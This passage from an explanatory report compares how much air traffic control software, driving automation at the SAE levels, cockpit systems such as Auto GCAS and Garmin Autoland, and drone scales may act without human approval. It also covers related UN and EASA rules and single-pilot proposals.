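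The simulations make that plausible, but they were too short to reveal rare failures, as were Bluebird's half-hour exams, and simulated crews may not behave like the pilots who ignored or misread early TCAS orders. NASA continued to study the division of work, and *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) examined how controllers and software could pass each other responsibility for resolving a conflict.

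### When it works to let software go first

The two functions in everyday use have little in common in the time they allow or the ease of undoing a mistake.

| Feature | Automatic handoff | TCAS | Automated conflict resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | Usually minutes | 15 to 35 seconds from the order | Minutes for early conflicts, much less for late ones |
| Reversibility | Easy, if the controllers can talk | Very limited | Needs another clearance and time for the crew to act |
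| Predictability | High: the aircraft keeps its route | High: a small set of vertical orders | Lower: many possible routes, with storms and schedules to consider |
| Agreed authority | The receiving controller accepts or refuses | The advisory overrides the controller | Needs a rule for each conflict |

Software can safely start an action without asking when people have time to correct it and a mistake changes little, as handoffs show. TCAS shows that it can also do so when people have almost no time, if waiting for them would be worse. Neither time nor reversibility is therefore essential in every case, but allowing a function that lacks both to act without asking requires a very good reason.

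Predictability and agreed authority look more important, because both successful functions have them. Pilots know the few orders that TCAS can give, and a receiving controller knows what an offered flight will do next. When pilots misunderstood TCAS orders or the rules were unclear about its authority, the system became much less safe, even though its calculations were sound. Two functions are too few to prove a general rule, but the Überlingen collision is strong evidence that agreed authority matters, because either of the competing solutions would have worked on its own.

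Automated conflict resolution is harder to justify than TCAS or automated handoffs. The main justification for TCAS is that a person would have too little time to decide, but conflict resolution often leaves enough time. A wrong clearance is also more dangerous than a wrong handoff. Under ICAO's rules, the presence of TCAS must not affect how much air traffic control an area needs, so planners can't use it to justify tighter traffic or fewer controllers. Conflict resolution software, by contrast, is attractive largely because it would let a sector hold more aircraft.

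It would also have to work alongside TCAS. Suppose ground software sends the eastbound jet a descent at 6:50, and five seconds later TCAS orders that jet to climb. The crew would face the same contradiction as the Tupolev's crew, with a computer in the controller's place. Newer versions of TCAS transmit their advisories to the ground, so the software could receive the order and stop sending contrary clearances. Its designers would still need to set a cutoff, before TCAS takes over, after which the software sends no new vertical clearance to either jet.

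## How the levels for road vehicles compare

Carmakers also let software start some actions. They describe their systems with the SAE scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and looks much like SESAR's, but its low levels mean something different. An SAE Level 2 car steers and brakes continuously by itself while the driver watches, whereas a controller with a SESAR Level 2 tool approves each solution before the software carries it out.

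### The driving task and the fallback

The road scale comes from the standard J3016, which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote with the standards organisation ISO. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines a few terms and uses them to define the levels.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic driving task | Operating the vehicle in traffic from moment to moment: steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding, planning manoeuvres and signalling | Changing lanes to pass a lorry |
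| Fallback | The response when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for | A driver takes over, or the software parks the car |
| Minimal risk condition | A stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash | Standing on the hard shoulder with hazard lights on |
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the system is designed to work | Slow motorway traffic in fair weather |

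The driving task does not include choosing the destination, route or departure time. The operational design domain is the road equivalent of the predefined scope at SESAR Level 4.

| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Operational design domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
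| 1, driver assistance | Software does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | Software | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Software | Software | A person, when needed | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | Software | Software | Software | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | Software | Software | Software | Unlimited |

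Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front, is at SAE Level 1. A car that also keeps itself in its lane is at Level 2. At both levels, the software detects some objects and events, but the driver has to deal with everything it misses.

At SAE Level 3, the person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road but must respond when the software signals for help. The software keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis confined to one city, the software can bring the car to a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. Level 5 covers every road and condition that a typical human driver could manage.

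A new edition of the standard seems to be close. ISO's working group began preparing a successor to ISO's version in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN's page *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists "SAE J3016-2026" on the agenda of a UN working group meeting scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

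SAE Level 2 is already common in some countries. In January and February 2026, 69 percent of new passenger cars in China had it, according to industry ministry figures in *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘 2026, *National Business Daily*).

### The same number, a different job

The SAE scale excludes much of what the SESAR scale counts as automation. SAE International leaves out systems that only inform or warn the driver, because the driver still does all the driving. A car that warned of every hazard and displayed the best response would therefore remain at SAE Level 0, while a control room tool that worked out several solutions to a conflict would be at SESAR Level 1.

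SAE International also excludes automatic emergency braking from its levels, because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. A car at SAE Level 0 can therefore brake hard without the driver's approval, which would break a rule that only humans may start an action. The closest equivalent in aviation is the Airbus function that lets the autopilot fly a TCAS order.

From SAE Level 1 upwards, software routinely starts actions. Adaptive cruise control, for example, brakes when the car ahead slows, without the driver's approval. The driver decides when to switch the system on and can switch it off immediately, but, as with a control room tool, switching it on isn't the same as starting each action it then takes.

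| Level | The person in an SAE-rated car | The controller on the 2025 SESAR scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Supervises software that steers or controls speed, and does the rest | Chooses a solution and carries it out |
| 2 | Supervises software that steers and controls speed | Approves or replaces each solution |
| 3 | Need not watch, but must take over when needed | Supervises, and overrides unsuitable decisions |
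| 4 | Never needs to take over | Supervises when the software asks |

Drivers must supervise the software at SAE Levels 1 and 2 but not at Level 3, which is where supervision begins on the SESAR scale. On both scales, software does more at higher levels, but someone who knows only the road scale would probably expect a controller at SESAR Level 3 to be free to look away.

The two scales also differ at Level 4. SESAR Level 4 software can call on the controller when it reaches the limit of its predefined scope. SAE International would classify a driving system that relied on a person in this way, even occasionally, as SAE Level 3. SESAR's "confined automation" is therefore closer to SAE Level 3 than to SAE Level 4, unless the software can also keep the aircraft safe when the controller doesn't respond.

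The SAE scale avoids one problem critics find in numbered levels by giving a level to each feature instead of to the whole car. The level applies only while that feature is on. One car could have adaptive cruise control at SAE Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic jam system at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. A control centre could likewise give separate levels to its handoffs and clearances.

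SAE International also calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", so the numbers are labels and SAE Level 4 isn't necessarily better than SAE Level 2. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people rank them anyway. It also describes proposals to adapt the ten-step scale for cars, partly because the SAE levels don't cover shared control between a driver and software. Other researchers have found the ten-step scale confusing too.

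### Why approval doesn't work for steering

A driver can't approve every correction to the steering. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second, and points one degree away from the direction of its lane. It drifts sideways at:

30 × sin 1° ≈ 0.52 metres a second

A drifting car with a metre to spare on each side leaves its lane in about two seconds. If the software made one correction a second and asked permission each time, the driver would have to answer 3,600 requests an hour, whereas the busy controller in the earlier example approved forty clearances. Software that helps with steering therefore has to act without asking first, and the driver can only supervise it.

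Aircraft also need continuous control, but pilots or autopilots provide it by keeping a jet on its heading and at its altitude. The controller gives separate instructions, which may be minutes apart, and usually has time to consider each one. In the head-on example, the controller had more than four minutes to give an instruction.

SAE International divides driving into three kinds of effort. Operational effort is the small, nearly automatic work of staying in the lane. Tactical effort includes deciding whether to overtake, and strategic effort includes choosing the route. A clearance to climb around another aircraft is much more like a decision to overtake than a turn of the steering wheel. A controller's tool is therefore best compared to software that changes lanes, even though most of what an SAE Level 2 car does is steer.

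### One car and many aircraft

A driver supervises one vehicle from inside it and feels the car pull to one side if a tyre bursts. SAE International relies on this at SAE Level 3, where the person must respond to an obvious failure even if the software gives no warning. When an aircraft has a problem, the crew feel it but the controller does not, so the crew have to report it before the controller can act.

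Controllers also have to divide their attention. A controller supervising 15 automated flights, looking at each for two seconds, would take 30 seconds to check them all. The two head-on jets would close another 8 miles in that time. A driver at SAE Level 2 must be ready to take over at any moment, and a controller could not supervise every flight in a full sector that closely.

Copying SAE Level 2 in a control room would require controllers to constantly supervise too many things. That is a reason to give them fewer things to supervise, either by requiring approval for every clearance or by leaving isolated flights entirely to software, as the ARGOS planners intend.

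### Where a car can stop

Road engineers can usually rely on the car being able to stop. If a sensor fails, SAE Level 4 software can steer the car onto the hard shoulder, turn on the hazard lights and call for help. If the software itself fails, a separate function may stop the car in its lane. Stopping there can be dangerous on a motorway, so SAE International allows designers to weigh it against driving on or pulling over.

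Some remote parking systems require the driver's consent throughout the manoeuvre. The driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself. If the driver lets go, either because a dog has run behind the car or by mistake, the car stops safely.

A car can wait on the hard shoulder for an hour, but an airliner has to keep flying. If a controller does not approve a climb to avoid another aircraft, the jet stays at its level and continues towards that aircraft. Clearances that keep aircraft apart without further instructions would give the controller some time, but less than a stopped car allows.

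This difference weakens one argument for copying the higher SAE levels. A developer can show that a car detects when it can't continue safely and then stops, without showing that it can handle every problem on the road. When air traffic control software can't continue, a person must be able to take over in time, or other software must be able to keep the traffic separated.

### Who starts a lane change

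UN vehicle regulations address who starts an action more directly than the SAE levels do. Regulation 79 distinguishes several categories of automated steering. In Category C, the car changes lanes when the driver commands it, for example by using the indicator. In Category D, the car finds an opportunity to change lanes and waits for the driver to confirm. In Category E, the car can keep finding opportunities and changing lanes without further command or confirmation.

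Two newer regulations apply the distinction to more capable systems. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help a driver who must keep watching the road. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at SAE Level 3, where the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. If the driver doesn't respond, the software must stop the car.

| How the lane change starts | What the driver does | Closest arrangement for a clearance |
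| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver commands it | Decides and supervises | The controller chooses a climb and tells software to send it |
| The driver confirms it | Accepts the proposal and supervises | SESAR Level 2, if the message goes at once |
| The system starts it under Regulation 171 | Supervises | SESAR Level 3 |
| The system starts it under Regulation 157 | Responds if asked to take over | SESAR Level 4 |

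The first three arrangements can all be SAE Level 2, because the software steers and controls speed while the driver watches. An SAE Level 2 label therefore doesn't show whether the car waits for permission before it overtakes. Similarly, an EASA Level 2A label doesn't show whether the software waits for permission before it issues a clearance.

Requiring a person's confirmation is safer on the road than it looks from the comparison with air traffic control. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour, 100 metres behind a lorry doing 90, would reach the lorry in 12 seconds if neither changed speed. If the driver ignores a suggestion to overtake, the car slows down and follows the lorry, whereas two jets on converging paths keep getting closer if the controller ignores a suggested climb.

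### System-initiated manoeuvres in 2026

The original text of Regulation 171, published by EUR-Lex, mentioned that some systems might be able to initiate manoeuvres. The software was expected to follow national traffic rules when it did so. When the driver initiated a manoeuvre, the system only assisted. The software therefore had more of the duty to drive lawfully in manoeuvres it initiated.

GlobalAutoRegs records that regulators later removed these references to avoid misinterpretation, because the task force writing the rules had not yet proposed approving such manoeuvres. The proposal came soon afterwards, and in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a set of changes, known as the 02 series, that allows system-initiated manoeuvres. UN regulators adopted the series in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries have six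 months to object to such an amendment, so the changes could not take effect before the end of the year.

Under the new rules, a car may carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking without explicit confirmation from the driver. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), published by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, describes the main conditions:

| Road | Driver's hands | Driver's eyes |
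| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | May be off the wheel | The system checks that the driver is looking ahead |
| Other roads, including city streets | Must be on the wheel | The system checks that the driver is looking ahead |

The safeguards all concern the driver's readiness to intervene, and none requires the driver to agree to the manoeuvre. Regulators have in effect replaced the driver's approval with a check that the driver is supervising, which is the opposite of what the National Research Council recommended for risky clearances.

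GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records doubts that some delegations raised in the working party's discussions. Norway's representative welcomed better monitoring of drivers but thought that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before changing the rules again. The head of the task force replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair said that the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations.

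That reply explains the timetable but doesn't say whether drivers coped with the last approved use. A regulator that adds a new use in good faith still needs to know that. The equivalent in air traffic control would be letting software start clearances because that was the next phase of a plan, before anyone had measured how controllers handled the uses already approved.

The working party is also considering where drivers may take their hands off the wheel under the previous version of the rules. An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would let systems operate without asking drivers to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. A GlobalAutoRegs summary from May defines such a road as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 kilometres an hour and a physical barrier between opposing traffic, with no junctions or crossings at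 road level. The working party sent the proposal forward for a vote in November.

A road's layout is easier to check than the complexity of a flight, because a stretch of motorway keeps its barrier and lanes from one minute to the next, though its traffic and weather can change. A similar rule for "basic" air traffic would have to depend on the other aircraft nearby, which can change course at any time.

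Regulators have separate rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which need no driver. They adopted the first global ones on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will have to test their systems, have their safety management audited, and monitor and record how the vehicles perform. Manufacturers have these duties because there may be no driver to supervise the vehicle.

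### What happens when drivers supervise

An SAE level describes what the driver is supposed to do, not what drivers actually do. SAE International assigns levels according to what the manufacturer intends, and no test can prove which level a system belongs to. A driver who stops watching at SAE Level 1 therefore still has the role of driver, and a person who falls asleep at Level 3 is still expected to take over.

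Crash investigations have found that some drivers weren't supervising the automation. In March 2018, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver hadn't braked or steered away, and had probably been distracted by a game on a phone. The US road safety regulator closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part.

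These cases show that supervision can fail with fatal results, but not how often. Investigators started with crashes, so they didn't count the times when a driver caught the software's mistake or the software caught the driver's. A fair estimate would need the distance people drove with the system on and a comparison with similar drivers on similar roads without it.

SAE International considers monitoring the driver mainly useful at SAE Levels 2 and 3. It reports that experience with SAE Level 1 features has not revealed significant misuse. This fits the idea that people stop paying attention once they have little left to do, since an SAE Level 1 driver still has to steer or control the speed. But its standard gives no figures, and drivers may also use SAE Level 1 features on different roads from the higher-level ones.

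ETSC thinks the new UN rules will make the problem worse. It argues that more capable systems turn drivers into passive supervisors, and that a camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether they are thinking about the road. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, points out that the driver remains fully responsible for what the car does. ETSC has an interest in stricter rules, and its statement cites extensive research but gives no numbers. Still, its point about cameras is sound, because some people in the automation experiments by Manzey and colleagues looked straight at contradictory information without taking it in.

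The legal position is similar in China. In February 2026, the country's highest court made clear that drivers remain responsible for safety after switching on driver assistance, according to a headline in the National Business Daily. The case involved a drunk man who had turned it on and gone to sleep in the passenger seat, although his legal responsibility gave him a strong reason to stay awake.

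Many people also misunderstand how automated their cars are. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no SAE Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. The same study found that drivers felt less responsible for safety when a system's name contained "auto" instead of "assist". Kim and colleagues expect hands-off systems that change lanes by themselves to be even harder to tell apart from SAE Level 3.

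The industry calls such systems "Level 2++", which adds to the confusion. SAE International doesn't allow fractional or qualified levels, because they make it unclear who is responsible for what. The industry uses the nickname because SAE Level 2 covers both cars that need the driver's command to overtake and cars that overtake without one, and buyers want to know which they are getting.

### How far this applies to controllers

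Controllers are unlikely to make the mistakes that come from advertising, because they train on a tool before using it, hold a licence for their sectors and work under procedures that their employer can enforce. A second controller may also notice when the first stops paying attention, whereas a private driver often drives alone and may have learned about the system from a salesperson. The 92 percent figure is therefore almost no evidence of what happens in a control room.

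The difficulty of watching reliable software is more likely to carry over from drivers to controllers, since training doesn't remove the limits of human attention. The studies of controllers and nuclear crews don't establish how large the effect is among professionals. Road crashes can't establish this either, because a driver at SAE Level 2 may have only seconds to respond, while a controller may have minutes. The extra time helps less if the controller needs it to work out which of 15 flights has the problem.

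Anyone applying road evidence to air traffic control has to match the human's job instead of the level number. A crash in which an SAE Level 2 driver failed to supervise is relevant to SESAR Level 3, where the software acts and the controller watches. It is much weaker evidence against SESAR Level 2, where the software waits for approval. The danger at that level is that the controller will approve without thinking, and the closest road evidence would come from drivers who confirm lane changes proposed by the car.

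A useful study would compare drivers who confirm each lane change with drivers whose cars change lanes without confirmation, on the same roads and with the same software, and count how often each group stopped an unsafe manoeuvre. The new UN rules make that comparison possible in ordinary traffic, provided manufacturers record whether the driver or the system started each manoeuvre and when the driver intervened. Without those records, investigators may be unable to tell whether a driver approved a bad lane change or failed to stop one. ETSC complains that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving these systems, whereas US manufacturers must report them to a national regulator.

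## How the levels for aircraft compare

Crewed aircraft have no single accepted scale like the SAE levels for road vehicles. Airliners could land automatically in fog decades before the SAE levels existed, and regulators approved each system separately. EASA's AI levels apply in cockpits as well as control centres, but an autopilot without AI has no EASA level. Drone regulators have proposed their own scale.

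### Modes and the severity of failures

Pilots usually describe cockpit automation by its modes. A mode is one job for the autopilot, such as holding a heading, climbing at a chosen rate or following the stored route. Pilots select separate modes for direction, height and thrust, and change them many times in a flight.

On most airliners, a pilot has to start the descent from cruise. The flight management system can calculate the best place to begin, but the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude until a pilot selects a lower one, normally after a controller has cleared the descent. The autopilot then starts many smaller actions without a pilot's approval, such as levelling off at the selected altitude.

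Regulators approve these functions by considering what would happen if each one failed. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits are:

| Severity | Example of the effect | Highest acceptable average rate | Development assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours | B |
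| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | D |

Engineers can estimate how often a circuit will fail, but they don't normally give software a failure rate, so the last column shows how rigorously they must develop and check it. This method doesn't require a pilot to approve each action. It can also make a display harder to certify than software that moves the aircraft, if a wrong reading could do more harm.

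### EASA's cockpit examples

EASA illustrated its 2024 guidance with several cockpit systems. The table pairs them with air traffic control tools that would fit the same definitions.

| EASA AI level | Cockpit system | Air traffic control tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | A camera-based aid that shows the pilot's position relative to the runway | A prediction of how fast a jet will climb |
| 1B | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends | A list of solutions to a conflict |
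| 2A | Software that taxis the aircraft along a route the crew has confirmed | Software that sends a climb the controller has approved |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot | Software that shares a sector's flights with the controller and can renegotiate the split |

Daedalean's landing aid is for small aircraft in daylight and good visibility. A neural network finds the runway in the camera image, and the display shows how far the aircraft is from the chosen glide path. The aid is at EASA Level 1A because it suggests no action. Connecting it to an autopilot would probably raise it to EASA Level 2 or higher. A climb prediction would likewise rise above Level 1A if software used it to send clearances.

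Daedalean's landing aid could contribute to a hazardous failure even as a display. EASA said in 2024 that it would at first accept only AI components that don't need assurance level A or B. The aid could therefore be at the lowest AI level and still be too critical to approve, unless other equipment limited the harm from a wrong reading.

The radio frequency example shows that a tool's AI level is a poor guide to its risk. The tool that suggests frequencies to pilots and the one that suggests climbs to controllers are both at EASA Level 1B. A pilot who accepts a wrong frequency may hear silence and can go back to the previous one, whereas a controller who accepts a wrong climb may send a jet towards another aircraft.

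EASA's guidance is inconsistent about the level of software that carries out a human's decision. EASA writes that only the user carries out the selected action at Level 1, then adds in a note that software may do so automatically without changing the level. Elsewhere, it places such software at Level 2A. If a controller picks a climb from a list and software sends it, a developer could find support for either level.

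Boeing's taxi system raises a similar problem at EASA Level 2A. The software monitors the radio for the flight's call sign, interprets the controller's taxi clearance and plans a route. The crew confirm the route and activate the system, which then steers, brakes and adjusts thrust. They can override it at any time.

The software in the example reads the clearance back to the controller without asking the crew first. EASA generally describes Level 2 as a partial release of authority, but its classification table gives the human full authority at Level 2A and partial authority at Level 2B. The automatic readback therefore looks like Level 2B. The example is still labelled 2A because nearly everything else in it fits that level, even though the guidance tells developers to choose the higher level when in doubt.

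If software misheard "hold short of the runway" and the pilots missed the mistake, the controller would have to catch it in the readback.

In 2024, EASA knew of no compelling Level 2 system outside research, so it invented its Level 2B example. In its scenario, a lone pilot is descending towards Frankfurt when the autopilot fails. A virtual co-pilot called Proxima takes over navigation, radio calls and failure handling while the pilot flies by hand. It also monitors the pilot's condition. Controllers would do the same job as now, but would tell the pilot if they suspected Proxima was malfunctioning.

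Newer cockpit projects can still involve much less automation. According to Ryan, EASA chose a decision aid called FOR-DEC AI as one of ten competition finalists in September 2026. It helps crews organise information and compare options, and its developer says the pilot still makes the decisions. That would fit EASA Level 1B.

### The drone scale

JARUS, a group of national aviation regulators that drafts recommendations for drones, has proposed six levels. It applies them to each function separately, so a drone could have one level for following its route and another for avoiding other aircraft.

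| JARUS level | Division of work | Closest level on the 2025 SESAR scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, manual operation | The human performs the function | None |
| 1, assisted operation | Software supports the human | 0 or 1 |
| 2, task reduction | Software does part of the task | 2, loosely |
| 3, supervised automation | Software performs the function while the human monitors it | 3 |
| 4, manage by exception | Software performs the function and alerts the human to problems | 4 |
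| 5, full automation | The human can't intervene in real time | None |

JARUS Level 4 is probably the closest match to a controller's future job, because one person may oversee many aircraft and respond only to alerts. EASA gives a similar example at its Level 3A, in which someone supervising a fleet of drones ends one flight after an alert. A controller, however, can't end an airliner's flight on the spot.

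JARUS Level 2 corresponds only weakly to SESAR Level 2, because software can reduce a drone pilot's task without proposing a solution or waiting for approval. Like EASA's levels, the JARUS levels don't show whether a human must start each action.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Some fighter aircraft can take control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the US Air Force's F-16s in 2014. It continuously predicts the path the jet would follow in an emergency pull-up and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot doesn't react and it is almost too late to avoid the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. The pilot can override the system and takes back control once the jet is safe.

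In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived. The instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The student's jet had software that pulled it out of the dive, and the student survived. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the software with saving more than ten pilots.

F-16s had ground warnings before Auto GCAS. A warning can help a distracted pilot, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to it, and a disoriented one may pull the wrong way. A system that required the pilot to press a button to approve the recovery would have the same weakness.

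Asking for approval would also require an earlier alert. Suppose a jet is descending at 600 feet a second. If the software gave the pilot two seconds to approve the pull-up, it would have to ask at least 1,200 feet higher than if it acted alone. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so these earlier alerts would interrupt many dives they intended to finish safely.

The designers ranked avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions. Pilots would switch off a safety system that kept pulling them out of normal manoeuvres. The system acts late, which keeps these interruptions rare.

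### Emergency autoland

Garmin's emergency Autoland is meant for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger or pilot can start it with a button, or it can start itself if it detects that the pilot isn't responding. The software then chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. As NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport* explains, the system takes full control. It also tells air traffic control its route and that it is going to land.

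Garmin introduced Emergency Autoland in 2019, and the FAA first certified it in 2020. More than 1,700 aircraft in service have it, according to King Air Magazine. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air B200 landed near Denver with two pilots on board. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated.

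The aircraft had lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Flying Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that Autoland activated automatically, and that the pilots chose to monitor it because of complex flying conditions. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* emphasizes their choice. The two accounts are compatible, since the software started the action and the pilots then allowed it to continue.

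Autoland's automated messages wrongly reported that the pilots were incapacitated. Controllers who believed the messages would have had no reason to ask the pilots what they wanted. The error was on the cautious side because it encouraged everyone to keep out of the way, but it shows that even a successful emergency system can be wrong about the condition of the people on board.

One safe landing is also very little evidence of how often Autoland would fail, so confidence in it still has to come mainly from testing and certification. The King Air's crew could have taken over, so their situation was somewhat different from the one Autoland is mainly meant for.

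### Why both systems skip the approval stage

Both systems can go straight from monitoring to acting, which is roughly step 7 of the ten-step scale. They don't wait for approval because the person who would give it may be unconscious. Doing nothing would also probably kill that person, so even an imperfect response can be better.

The tasks are also narrow. Auto GCAS has one basic recovery manoeuvre, and Autoland has one goal, although reaching it takes many steps. People don't have to supervise either system for hours while it does routine work, so they are less likely to become complacent than with a tool they use every day.

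These reasons do little to justify software that resolves routine conflicts between airliners, because the controller is normally awake and has minutes to decide. The fighter and the King Air are a better argument for a last-resort function that acts when a controller hasn't responded.

In the head-on example, such a function would need to act before 5:41, even on the faster estimate of a level change. It would also have to check that the controller wasn't already dealing with the conflict by voice.

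### Airliners with fewer pilots

EASA has been much more cautious about removing a healthy pilot from the cockpit. According to EASA, EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. In a separate report for EASA, the research project also examined flights with only one pilot from take-off to landing.

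*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the cruise proposal for EASA, using research literature, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. The resting pilot would be away for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Under existing guidance, a pilot may take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly.

The first problem is noticing that the remaining pilot has become ill. In one simulation study, another pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice. The study found that cameras and heart-rate sensors could not yet detect incapacitation as well as a human colleague, particularly if it was only partial. A jet at 480 knots travels 12 nautical miles in 90 seconds, and two jets flying head-on at that speed close 24. A controller trying to separate them might be the first to notice that a pilot was not answering.

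The resting pilot may also be unfit to take over immediately. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, during which the jet would fly 280 miles. Pilots in one experiment handled an engine fire equally well with and without the new arrangement, and showed no measurable effect of grogginess. But few people took part, and crews said they found it hard to start working as a team again.

Rutten and colleagues found no replacement for the second pilot's checks. In one simulator session, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers didn't think it could provide checks in every relevant situation.

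Even a toilet break is a safety problem when one pilot flies while the other rests. Healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between toilet visits on average, and a rest period can last up to two and a half hours, so some would need to leave the controls before it ends. The resting pilot would then have to take over, possibly while still half asleep.

Rutten and colleagues could not show that the arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, which is a weaker finding than showing that it would be unsafe. Manufacturers had not given them details of some of the proposed systems, so they couldn't judge how well these would work. Their analysis assumed a working autopilot, and the main difficulties were still in replacing the second pilot.

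EASA responded by delaying the change. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wanted more research and new technology first. By November 2025, EASA had shifted part of its rulemaking towards "Smart Cockpits", according to ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025). ALPA, a North American pilots' union, opposes smaller crews and warned that the pressure for them continued. The new target for a decision is 2030, according to the headline of Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

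In 2026, the two-pilot rule remained in place while EASA proposed guidance for AI operations with no human present. The agency can study such systems without accepting them on airliners. In its September 2026 conference paper, it also began asking whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". The cruise proposal fails that test if it relies on a sleeping pilot to be ready at once.

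In a separate dispute in the United States, the FAA withdrew exemptions in September 2026 that had let some Cessna Citation business jets fly with one pilot. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*, reports that the head of the agency supported looking for alternatives, including approving a modification to the aircraft. These jets are much smaller than the airliners in EASA's study, so the dispute isn't evidence that the FAA was ready to remove a pilot from airliners.

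EASA's concerns apply fairly directly to a control centre that plans to leave one controller on duty at night with automated traffic. A second controller, like a second pilot, can notice that the first is ill or has made a mistake with a clearance. At Zurich in 2002, the second controller was resting when the first lost track of two aircraft, which then collided.

### Taking back one aircraft or a whole sector

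A pilot who distrusts the autopilot can usually disconnect it with a button and fly the aircraft by hand. The controls respond immediately, even if the pilot needs time to understand the problem. An air traffic controller can also switch off automation, but aircraft will keep following the clearances the automation has already sent.

If the software has sent bad clearances to 12 flights and each correction takes 15 seconds on the radio, the controller needs three minutes to correct them all. Two jets flying toward each other can close a gap of 48 miles in that time. Data link might be faster, but the crews would still have to read, accept and carry out the messages. The controller would also have to decide which flights to correct first.

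The extra people between a controller and an aircraft can also prevent accidents. A crew can question a clearance that would take their jet into a storm, so air traffic control software has a check that some aircraft systems lack. Auto GCAS, for example, can act when a fighter pilot is unconscious and unable to question it. However, pilots may not know about another aircraft in the way.

A failure in a control centre can affect many aircraft at once. An autopilot fault normally begins with one aircraft, and its crew can ask the controller to keep others clear. If a sector's software sends several jets to the wrong altitudes, moving one away from danger may put it in another's path. Testing whether a pilot can override automation in one cockpit therefore doesn't show that a controller could recover from a failure of the same kind of automation.
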